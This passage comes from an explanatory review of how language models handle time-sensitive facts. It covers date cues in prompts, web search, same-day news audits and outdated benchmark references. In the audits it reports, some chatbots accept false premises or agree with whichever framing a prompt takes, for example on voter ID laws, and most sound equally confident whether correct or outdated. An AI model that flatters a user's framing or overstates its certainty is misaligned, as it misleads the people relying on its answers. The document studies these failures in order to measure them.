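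Other studies found smaller benefits. *When Facts Change* (2025) reports that models hold recent knowledge that is hard to elicit without explicit prompting, but according to Phan and Nguyen's summary, a date hint changed accuracy little in that study. Phan and Nguyen also describe a 2026 test by Hossain and colleagues in which, for 4% to 10% of the handovers tested, four models preferred an earlier office holder to a later one they had also learned. A one-line date cue corrected 61% to 81% of those cases, or at most about 8% of all the handovers.

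In *Carpe Diem* (2023), adding "As of May 2023" to questions made older models considerably less accurate. When a question asked for a date, they tended to repeat the one in the prompt.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A date in the prompt can correct an answer only if the model has learned the new fact and would otherwise give the old one. The Vietnamese reform produced many such cases at once, because decades of text refer to the old provinces and the models' training ended soon after the change.

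### Today's date and facts the model has not learned

Adding "Today is 1 December 2026" can't supply a fact that is in neither the model's parameters nor the prompt, such as Burnham's appointment. The date might even do harm, because it could make the model less likely to name Starmer and lead it to guess the wrong successor, replacing a stale answer with a confabulation.

A model can infer some facts from the date alone. A model told that the year is 2030 can infer that the US presidential term that began in January 2025 has ended, but not who won the next election.

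The date also lets a model estimate the risk that its answer is out of date, as in the earlier example of a city's mayor. Britain had six changes of prime minister in about ten years, or 0.6 a year. If they came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 14 months from the end of September 2025 to 1 December 2026 would be

e^(−0.6 × 14/12) ≈ 0.50.

A model with a September 2025 cutoff should therefore be only about 50% confident that Starmer is still in office. It could abstain, add a caveat ("Keir Starmer, as of September 2025, but this may have changed") or run a search if it can.

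We have little evidence on how often models reason like this. The Vietnamese results are discouraging. Most models still named only the old province when the system prompt included today's date, which gives a user no sign that the answer is outdated. But those models had learned the new facts, so the test doesn't show how often a date would lead a model to add a caveat about something it has never learned.

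### Telling a model that its knowledge ended earlier

Researchers who test forecasting sometimes want a model to disregard part of its training text, because it can't fairly "predict" a 2023 share price that the text contains. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether a prompt could make DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o answer as if their training text ended at an earlier date.

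The success rate depended on what the models had to ignore:

- For direct facts, it averaged about 82.5%. With a cutoff in 2022, for instance, the US president should be Joe Biden.
- For changed word meanings, it was about 70%. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- For facts that depend on a later event, it was only about 19%.

A question about the year of the Tokyo Olympics is an example of the hardest kind. In 2018 the organizers planned to hold the Games in 2020, but the pandemic delayed them until 2021. A model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should therefore answer 2020. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to notice that the date it knows, 2021, resulted from something that happened after its supposed cutoff.

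Models that reason at length before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o.

The scoring makes some of these rates look better than they are. Questions about direct facts and causally linked facts offered two answers, one for each cutoff, so a model choosing at random would succeed about half the time. For word meanings, the researchers counted any shift toward the older meaning as a success, so a 70% success rate doesn't mean 70% of replies gave the old definition.

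The Olympics question also shows that "as of 2018" can refer either to what was true in 2018 or to what people could have known then. Both readings usually give the same answer for the name of a president, but they may not for a planned event. The Games took place in 2021, for example, which nobody in 2018 could have known. An evaluator who adds a date cue to such a question has to decide which reading the reference answer follows.

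### Dates that conflict with the rest of the prompt

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests five skills, two of which involve problems with dates in the prompt. In one, the model receives a document from a different period than the question asks about. For example, a user might ask who is prime minister in December 2026 and attach an article from 2025. In the other, the question contains an invalid date, and the model should refuse to answer. A simple example would be "Who was prime minister on 31 February 2025?"

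GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 15 models, at 79 out of 100, but all of them had trouble with documents from the wrong period. The average covers all five skills, so it doesn't measure how often a model detected an invalid date.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of misleading descriptions of a period. Their 866 questions come from English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question has a short introduction that sets the context, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897", and a good answer has to fit that context. They shuffled the introductions so that GPT-5.4 received questions with the wrong contexts.

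| Type of question | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 89.9 | 83.7 |
| Writing a passage or dialogue | 68.0 | 54.3 |
| Knowledge and inference | 93.1 | 85.9 |

The scores fell by 6 to 14 points, so GPT-5.4 was using the introductions. Writing scores fell most, as we would expect, because the setting largely determines what counts as a good passage. A wrong introduction lowered knowledge scores less, probably because many of those questions have the same answer in any decade.

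We can't attribute the whole drop to dates, though, because the introductions also include details such as the writer's nationality and occupation and the kind of book. Shuffling them could have paired a question about an Indian historian in the 1920s with the introduction for an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Changing only the year would isolate the effect of the date, but the paper doesn't report that test.

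### Dates that the user never sees

Some chatbots and model providers automatically insert the current date into the system prompt. An evaluator who believes that a test has no date cue may therefore be giving the model a different date every day.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with every date in 2024, changing only the date. None of the correct answers depended on the date. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the best date was 2.5 points higher than on the worst, averaged over models and tests, and the largest gap was 6 points. On math problems, the average gap was almost 8 points and the largest was 14.

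No date was consistently better than the others, so the effect is essentially noise. Comparing the best and worst days of a year also exaggerates the difference between two typical days. Still, moving the date from 26 to 27 June 2024 changed the order of the top five models on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found less effect on overall accuracy. Changing the prompt from one plausible date to another flipped some answers in every model tested, but only Llama 3 models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, and only with dates chosen to cause trouble. Given those dates, they often refused to answer. In one refusal, the model said that its knowledge ended in December 2023 and that the current year was 3846. These were standard test questions that the model had answered correctly without the strange date. Such caution would be sensible for a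 question whose answer may have changed, such as who is prime minister.

If an evaluator tested stable and changing questions on different days, noise of a few points could hide or create a small accuracy gap between the two groups. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the system prompt or, where that isn't possible, using one fixed date and reporting it. A fixed date seems better for questions about changing facts, because without a date the model has no way to tell how old its knowledge is.

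The fixed date should match the as-of date of the reference answers. If the reference answers are correct as of 1 December 2026 but the system prompt gives the date as 1 March 2025, a model that answers "Keir Starmer" is right for the date in its prompt but is marked wrong.

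## Does live web search remove the risk?

A web search can give a model a fact that it never learned, which a date in the prompt can't do. Many chatbots now send queries to a search engine, read some of the results and base their answers on them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Live web search greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news, and four scored above 90%. Switching search off lowered scores on questions from the BBC's US and Canada service from 89–97% to 51–61%. Web pages can still be out of date, though, and a system can pick the wrong page or misuse the right one.

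### Where a search can go wrong

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot on 1 September 2026 who the British prime minister is. The model's training text ends in September 2025, so it needs a search to get from "Keir Starmer" to "Andy Burnham". It can fail at any of four steps:

1. The model decides whether to search. If it treats the question as one it can already answer, it names Starmer from memory. GPT-4o's decisions to search fitted the linguists' tags in EverGreenQA well, but not perfectly.
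2. The search engine returns some pages. They might include a profile of Starmer from 2025 and no report of the handover. For an obscure post, there may be no recent page to find.
3. The model chooses between its sources. If it has both the old profile and a news report from July 2026, it has to notice the dates and prefer the newer page to the older one, and also to its own memory.
4. The model writes the answer. A chatbot that read the news on 18 July 2026, two days before the handover, and called Burnham prime minister would have been presenting a future event as a fact.

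An evaluator can rarely tell from the answer alone which step failed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and describes three tests that can separate the causes. An evaluator can give the model a verified passage, replace that passage with a plausible false one, or move it to a different place in the prompt. If the model names Burnham when given the July report but Starmer when it has to search, the fault is in the first two steps. If it names Burnham only when the report is at the end of the prompt, it had the evidence but failed to use it.

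Counting pages is a poor way to choose between conflicting answers. Huang points out that several retrieved pages may come from a single article, so three copies of the 2025 profile are no better evidence than one. Labeling each passage with its source has so far produced only small gains. In one experiment Huang describes, source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one question set and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

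### FreshPrompt, an early measure of the gain

Vu and colleagues also tested what search adds, using a method they named FreshPrompt. In April 2023 they sent each FreshQA question, word for word, to Google and collected short extracts from the results, noting the source and date of each. They gave GPT-4 the ten most recent extracts in date order, with the newest nearest the question. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt showed it how to reason from dated evidence to a current answer.

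These are the scores under strict grading, in percent.

| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3 | 94.4 |
| Slow-changing | 4.0 | 77.6 |
| Fast-changing | 12.0 | 59.2 |
| False premise | 33.9 | 71.0 |
| All | 28.6 | 75.6 |

Part of the overall 47-point gain comes from how answers were phrased, because strict grading penalizes most cutoff disclaimers. Under relaxed grading, the gain was 31 points. Search also raised the score on never-changing questions by 30 points, so it supplied old facts that GPT-4 had missed as well as new ones. The score on fast-changing questions rose by more than that, but was still 35 points lower than the score on never-changing questions.

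More search extracts helped, though each addition helped less. GPT-4 answered 40% of fast-changing questions correctly with one extract, 56% with five, 59% with ten and 61% with fifteen. The order of the extracts mattered less. In a version of the prompt without sources and dates, overall accuracy was 74.8% when the extracts were sorted by date and 72.4% when they were shuffled.

Vu and colleagues also tried telling the models to check whether a question's premise was valid. For the older GPT-3.5, this raised the score on questions with false premises from 36% to 60%, but cut the score on questions with valid premises from 63% to 27%. GPT-4 gained six points on false premises and lost only three on valid ones. An instruction that helps a model catch outdated premises can therefore also make it reject sound ones.

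These figures are now dated because FreshPrompt made one search per question, while many current systems can search several times and open the pages they find. Its main result was that search improved accuracy on every type of question, but accuracy on fast-changing facts still lagged. That is still a useful starting point for the newer tests.

### When the old page is still there

A search engine can return outdated pages alongside current ones. Ouyang and colleagues built the HoH benchmark to measure the harm this does. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences whose facts had changed. For example, one copy of the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook lists him with the Los Angeles Clippers, and the next month's lists him with the Denver Nuggets. A language model turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated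 one.

The benchmark has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents. Its search engine holds both old and new versions of the articles and ranks newer text higher, roughly as a commercial search engine would.

Outdated information in the prompt lowered the performance of widely used models by at least 20%, even when the prompt also contained the current passage. Some models did worse than random guessing. Ouyang and colleagues also found that models with no retrieved text tended to reply "unknown" or "unsure", while models with outdated text gave confident wrong answers. A poor search can therefore be worse for the user than no search, because it can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

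In FreshPrompt, by contrast, adding more search results, including conflicting ones, raised accuracy. An extra Google result might contain the right answer, whereas in HoH the model already has the right answer and the outdated passage can only mislead it. FreshPrompt also gave the model the dates and showed it how to use them. Together, the two results suggest that old pages do most harm when nothing prompts the model to compare dates. HoH appeared in March 2025, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current models.

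The British consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to calculate capital gains tax. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT advised people looking for a lost pension to contact the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Either error could have come from an old page or from the model's memory.

### Questions about the same day's news

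The test by Suzgun and colleagues is some of the best evidence that search works. For 14 days in February 2026, they took articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, 2,100 in total. Each question was about a detail, such as a figure, place or quotation, and had five answer choices. The chatbots had their usual search tools.

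Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Every model's training cutoff came before the test, so none could have learned the news in training.

Several features of the test made it easier than ordinary use. The questions were multiple choice, which lets a model rule out unlikely answers. When the researchers repeated the test on one day in April and made the chatbots write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The questions also stated the day's date, which people rarely do, and drew on BBC stories, which are easy to find because other outlets cover the same events.

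#### What caused the errors

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, and the majority decided.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant page, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave a reply that the scoring program couldn't read | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
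| Misread the right page | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

More than 70% of the errors happened at the second step, finding the right page. Once a chatbot had that page, it nearly always gave the right answer.

Outdated information accounts for only 1.8% of the errors, probably in large part because of the kind of question asked. A new detail from that morning's news, such as where a second round of peace talks took place, often has no earlier answer for a model to repeat, unlike a question about who holds an office. Suzgun and colleagues also think the figure is too low, because confusion about time often occurs within the "related page" category, for instance when a model mistakes an article's publication date for the date of the event. All of these shares are approximate, since all three judging models agreed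 on only 54.5% of the errors.

Some errors come from disagreements between sources. A BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language reports put them at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that relied on the English reports was marked wrong, although its answer was defensible. This happened often in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

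#### When the question is wrong

High scores depended on accurate questions. Suzgun and colleagues took a set of questions about American and Canadian news, changed one fact in each, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked about the make-up of a group of six avalanche survivors, but the BBC had described the nine people who died.

The four chatbots in this test scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, close to the 17% that guessing would give. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude detected 78% of the false premises but often still chose a wrong option.

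Suzgun and colleagues describe models that accept the user's version of events and then search for material consistent with it. The same thing could happen with a premise that has become false over time, since a search for "Prime Minister Starmer" will still return many pages that call him prime minister. The test doesn't measure this directly, because the researchers invented their false premises instead of using outdated ones. It also used only 100 questions per model, all in English.

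### The same 22 questions every day

Asking a chatbot each question once can't show whether it would give the same answer tomorrow. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. According to TRT Haber, the test began in mid-July and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

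The fact checkers scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Timeliness covers both whether an answer is current and whether the model recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the daily repetition is meant to expose inconsistencies.

Full Fact calls the overall results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The failures that TRT Haber describes have different causes.

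#### An old rate for asylum support

When the fact checkers asked how much money asylum seekers get to live on, several chatbots quoted a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. In some answers, Gemini and Claude presented the old figure as the current one.

The £8.86 answer is stale, because the rate had changed more than a year before the test began. A model with a recent cutoff could have learned the new rate in training, and one with an older cutoff could have found it by searching. But a system that finds only a 2024 page giving £8.86 has no sign that the rate has since changed. For someone who depends on the money, this mistake matters more than a wrong answer about a board-game prize.

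#### The wrong prime minister

On 15 September, eight weeks after Burnham took office, DeepSeek named Starmer as prime minister. By then, almost any search for the prime minister would have turned up pages about Burnham. DeepSeek most likely answered from memory, a failure at the first step, but one reply isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

#### A football answer that changed from day to day

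The fact checkers also asked when England last won a major football tournament. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team also won the championship in 2022, so the wrong answer was out of date.

What a model learned in training doesn't change from one day to the next. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, it may have searched the web on only one of those days, or its searches may have returned different pages. Chatbots also generate text partly at random, and companies sometimes replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

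This limits what we can learn from any audit that asks each question once. If a chatbot gives the current answer on 60% of days, a one-day test has a 40% chance of marking it wrong. The average over thousands of questions will still be about right, but the result for a single question could be due to chance.

#### A subtraction that went wrong

Another question asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures. On 4 August, however, Gemini gave 12,210. The fact checkers worked out that it had taken the total for the year up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July:

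14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210.

The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August. Both numbers Gemini used were up to date, so a newer page would not have prevented the error, but quoting the official total for January to June would have.

An evaluator who assumed that every error about 2026 came from outdated knowledge would misread this one.

#### How much weight the test can bear

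Five chatbots answering 22 questions for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers. That is plenty for studying how an answer varies from day to day, but much weaker evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general, because the answers cover only 22 questions.

Some of the weaknesses were unrelated to time. Full Fact found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The answer to "Do I need ID to vote?" depends on the place as well as the date.

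Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, sees tone as the main problem. According to TRT Haber, he told reporters that answers sound equally confident whether they are correct, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. Users therefore can't tell from the wording which answers to check.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

Web search works for finding out who a new prime minister is because reliable pages publish the name within minutes. But when a false claim starts to spread, the first pages to mention it may repeat it without correcting it.

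In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact reporters put neutral questions about claims they were checking to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. They asked just before publishing their articles and again once the articles were online. In five months they found 39 major errors, 33 in answers given before publication and six in answers given afterwards.

The figure of 39 can't be read as an error rate, because one entry on Full Fact's list can cover several models and Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions. Most of the entries concern the origin of an image or video, such as a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia that Grok placed in Tel Aviv. Recognizing a picture is a different skill from keeping up with a changing fact, so these errors can't all be due to timing.

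The second round of questions is more informative because the claim stayed the same while the available evidence improved. Several models had identified a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and all of them answered correctly after the fact check appeared. Grok also corrected its answer about the ambulances in Golders Green, citing the fact check. But when the reporters asked again about an AI-generated picture of the Earth from the Artemis II mission, two Gemini models still identified it as real, while Grok and a third Gemini model had changed their answers. A search can help only once a correct page exists, and even then some models fail to find or use it.

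In one case, Grok fixed one error but then got a recent event wrong. The reporters had asked whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly said no but attributed to Mamdani a remark he had never made. After the fact check came out, Grok dropped the invented remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, although he had taken office at the start of the year. A model that relied on older text about the city could make this mistake even while citing a new article, but one reply can't establish the cause.

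OpenAI and Google both objected to the trial. The reporters had used an API, which software developers use to reach the models, and OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. It added that some prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video itself. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them.

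These are fair points about what ordinary users see. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact checks would have been available to search. The retest therefore can't show how the website would have answered before the claims were fact-checked.

#### How NewsGuard's timing affects its rates

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, also tests chatbots on false claims while they are spreading. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), it tested 11 chatbots on ten provably false claims that were circulating in January. On average, the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, compared with 35% in August 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025).

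NewsGuard's 28% rate applies to questions about false claims that people are sharing, not to chatbots' answers about the news in general. Every test question is therefore about something that could mislead a search. NewsGuard also tests the claims early, when few corrections exist. Full Fact's second-round results suggest that the same claims would produce a lower rate a few weeks later, at least for the chatbots that find the corrections.

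This timing suits NewsGuard's purpose, because false claims do most of their damage while they are new. But it makes audits harder to compare over time, because each one uses a different set of only ten claims. Replacing one claim that every chatbot rejects with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the average by ten points. The fall from 35% to 28% could reflect better chatbots or easier claims.

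The trend is also harder to interpret because chatbots in earlier audits often declined to answer questions about the news, which NewsGuard counted as a failure in a broader measure. A chatbot that starts to search and stops declining can repeat more false claims than before while also answering more questions correctly. Declining may have been the better reply when nobody had been able to check a claim.

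### Which tests compare current questions with settled ones

Most of these audits include only questions about current matters, so they can show that chatbots make errors on the news, but not that chatbots make more errors there than on other questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an account of a study from May 2026, describes one of the few large audits that covered both kinds of question.

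| Test | Questions | Does it compare current with settled questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | FreshQA | Yes, by speed of change |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Facts that changed on Wikipedia | No, it measures the effect of outdated text |
| Suzgun and colleagues | The same day's BBC news | No |
| Full Fact, daily questions | 22 factual and civic questions | No, it scores five qualities of the answers |
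| Full Fact, earlier trial | Claims about to get a fact check | No, it compares answers before and after |
| NewsGuard | Ten false claims then spreading | No |
| Forum AI | 3,136 prompts, mostly on news and politics | Yes, "evergreen" with breaking news |

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put its 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 responses. About 30% of the responses contained at least one factual error. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that 26% of responses to prompts tagged evergreen had an error, compared with 44% for prompts tagged breaking news.

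The 18-point difference is in the expected direction, but the 26% error rate on evergreen prompts is just as important. If breaking-news prompts would otherwise have had that same error rate, more than half of their errors would have occurred anyway.

The two groups may also differ in subject. Statement gives error rates of 45% for prompts about Iran and war powers and 27% for those about the economy, prices and tariffs, also a difference of 18 points. If many of the breaking-news prompts were about Iran, the subject could explain part of the gap between the tags.

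#### An AI model did the grading

According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the chatbots. The company had recruited experts, including former cabinet officials, economists and journalists, to define good answers. It then adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

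That leaves 14% disagreement, which is large compared with some of the results. If the disagreements about factual accuracy were spread evenly at that rate, the judges would have flagged about 14% of the answers from a chatbot that made no errors. They flagged only 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so the disagreements must be concentrated in certain kinds of answer.

The AI judge's mistakes could distort the comparison between tags if they are concentrated in breaking news. When it checks an answer about that morning's events, the judge has few sources to rely on, just like the chatbot it is grading. The true gap would be smaller than 18 points if the judge often mistook new facts for errors, and larger if it often missed errors because it couldn't check them. Having people grade a sample from each group would help to settle this.

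#### Why two audits can rank chatbots in opposite orders

Forum AI found errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's responses, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues three months earlier, Grok 4 came second of six and GPT-5 came fifth.

The companies may have changed their models between the two audits, but the audits also measured different things. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one detail at a time. Forum AI counted a response as wrong if it contained any factual error, which penalizes long answers. If each statement has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with one statement is wrong 2% of the time, while an answer with 25 statements contains at least one error 40% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40). A chatbot could therefore do well in one audit and badly in the other even if its individual statements were equally reliable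 in both.

Citations are no guide to accuracy in either audit. In Forum AI's study, Claude had the highest average score for source quality despite its high error rate. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. Readers still have to check whether a cited page is current and supports the answer.

### What search does for disputed questions

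On a disputed question, a search mainly affects which side's material the model reads. Forum AI tested this with two prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever version it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both versions without endorsing either.

The choice of sources can bias an answer even when every sentence in it is true. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited an online firearms retailer's website, while better answers relied on polling organisations such as Pew and Gallup. About 15% of all responses cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, compared with 35% of responses on foreign policy.

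Almost a quarter of the responses failed the check for neutrality. That figure depends on the judges even more than the error rates do, because informed people disagree about whether an answer leans to one side. The Straits Times also reports that 90% of answers about elections failed, but this counts any failure of accuracy, neutrality or sourcing. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failing answers must have failed only on neutrality or sourcing.

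## When is the benchmark out of date rather than the model?

A reference answer can go out of date just as a model's knowledge can. Suppose an evaluator wrote the question "Who is the UK prime minister?" in 2025, with "Keir Starmer" as the reference answer, and still uses it in December 2026. A chatbot that searches the web and answers "Andy Burnham" is marked wrong, while a model with no information from after 2025 is marked correct for answering "Keir Starmer".

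*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SelfAware, a question set released in 2023. One question is which country has the largest population, and the reference answer is China, although India has overtaken it. SelfAware draws on older question sets, so some of its answers may already have been outdated when it was released.

An evaluator with a dated list of past answers can usually tell easily whether the model or the reference is out of date. When the question is who holds an office, the reference is probably outdated if the model's answer is a later holder than the reference answer, and the model is probably outdated if its answer is an earlier one. But many benchmarks store one answer and no date, so somebody has to look up every answer that might have changed.

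### How Jiang and colleagues measured aging

The researchers examined five benchmarks: TriviaQA, BoolQ (which has yes/no questions), Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. They tested eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024: four Llama models, two Qwen models, Ministral 8B and GPT-4o-mini.

The work had three stages:

1. Qwen2.5-14B picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a verifiable answer that can change. It judged each question three times, and the majority decided.
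2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, the researchers searched for the current answers. They tried Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer from what they found. If Wikipedia didn't cover the question, a model split it into smaller questions and searched Google up to 15 times, until Qwen2.5-14B judged the evidence sufficient.
3. A language model compared the benchmark's reference answer, the current answer and the tested model's reply, and decided which of them stated the same fact.

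For each time-sensitive question, let *g* be the benchmark's reference answer, *c* the current answer and *m* the model's reply. If there are *n* such questions, the three metrics are

Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions where *g* ≠ *c*) / *n*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number where *m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *g*) / *n*

Temporal Alignment Gap = (number where *m* = *c*) / *n* − (number where *m* = *g*) / *n*.

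The drift score describes only the benchmark. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and is marked wrong. The gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the old reference answers.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions, and 30 of them have outdated reference answers. On those 30, a model gives the current answer 22 times, the old answer 5 times and some other answer 3 times. It gets 50 of the other 70 right.

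| Reference answer | Questions | Replies that match the old reference | Replies that match the current answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 30 | 5 | 22 |
| Still correct | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 72 |

The model scores 55% with the old references and 72% with current ones, a gap of 17 points. The drift score is 30% and the misleading rate is 22%. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the model also gains five points for outdated answers when scored with the old references. If it had given the old answer 22 times and the current one 5 times, the gap would be −17 points, and the old references would overstate its accuracy.

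### How many references had gone out of date

The drift scores are shares of the time-sensitive questions only, not of the whole benchmark. The last column below converts them.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Outdated references, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 251 of 11,313 | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 450 of 3,270 | 63.78% | 8.8% |
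| Natural Questions | 2019 | 798 of 7,830 | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 160 of 817 | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 276 of 2,475 | 28.26% | 3.2% |

TriviaQA's score of 37% therefore covers about 93 of its more than 11,000 questions. These shares also depend on how researchers identify changeable questions, since the EverGreenQA classifier flagged a larger share of the questions in both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are doubtful for reasons explained below.

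The last column comes from a peer reviewer, who called it the most interesting number and criticized the paper for leaving it out. Jiang and colleagues argued in their published reply that this number understates the problem, because only the time-sensitive questions are affected. I think both figures are useful, but for different purposes. Outdated references can change a model's total score on TriviaQA by at most 0.8 points, so someone who reports only the total can almost ignore them. They matter much more for a separate score on changing facts, because more than a third of the references behind that score could be wrong.

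The age of a benchmark doesn't predict its drift score very well. TruthfulQA is three years newer than Natural Questions but has a higher score. The subjects of the questions probably matter too, since questions about office holders should go out of date faster than questions about capitals.

### What outdated references do to scores

Across the eight models and five benchmarks, the misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24% and was above 10% in 32 of the 40 cases. The effect on measured accuracy differed a lot between models. These are two models' scores on time-sensitive questions, in percent.

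| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini, old references | GPT-4o-mini, current answers | Llama 3.1 8B, old references | Llama 3.1 8B, current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 44 | 52 | 38 | 35 |
| BoolQ | 73 | 78 | 70 | 58 |
| Natural Questions | 24 | 37 | 23 | 23 |
| TruthfulQA | 36 | 51 | 27 | 24 |
| SelfAware | 25 | 40 | 22 | 29 |

GPT-4o-mini did better with current answers on all five benchmarks, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse on three of them. Across all the models, results were better with current answers in 28 of 40 comparisons. These included all 20 for the GPT, Qwen and Ministral models but only 8 of the 20 for the Llama models.

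Outdated references can also reverse a ranking. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B beats Qwen2.5-14B by 70% to 59% with the old references but loses by 58% to 64% with current answers. A reversed ranking matters more than a few lost points, because people mostly use benchmarks to compare models.

Within the Qwen family, larger models agreed more with current answers than smaller ones did. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the larger models' training data include more recent information, but they didn't test this.

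Each BoolQ question comes with a passage of text, which the researchers left out of the main test. When they included the passages, every model agreed more with the old references than with current answers. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with current answers went from 4 points above its agreement with the old references to 15 points below. The researchers describe this as outdated text misleading the models, much as old search results can. But BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing the task as intended, even if the facts have changed since.

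#### Adjusting the total score

Jiang and colleagues also correct a model's total score for the benchmark's aging. They multiply the gap by the share of benchmark questions that are time-sensitive and add the result to the original accuracy. If the 100 questions in the worked example were a tenth of a benchmark, the correction would add 1.7 points.

A second version uses the misleading rate instead of the gap. It restores the points the model lost for current answers but doesn't remove the ones it gained for old answers. For the time-sensitive questions in the example, it gives 55% + 22% = 77%, the score the model would get if graders accepted either the old or the current answer. The version based on the gap is therefore the better estimate of current accuracy.

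### How reliable the drift scores are

Jiang and colleagues presented the study in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the public reviews, the reviewers generally accepted that benchmarks go out of date and found the metrics useful. They mainly objected that the paper offered no remedy and used language models for most of the work, with limited human checking.

#### Errors in the search for current answers

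The researchers' human checks show that the automatic search made errors. Three people reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6). If the other 10.5% were wrong and never matched the reference by chance, a benchmark in which nothing had changed would still get a drift score of about 10%, and SelfAware's true drift score would be about 20% instead of 28%.

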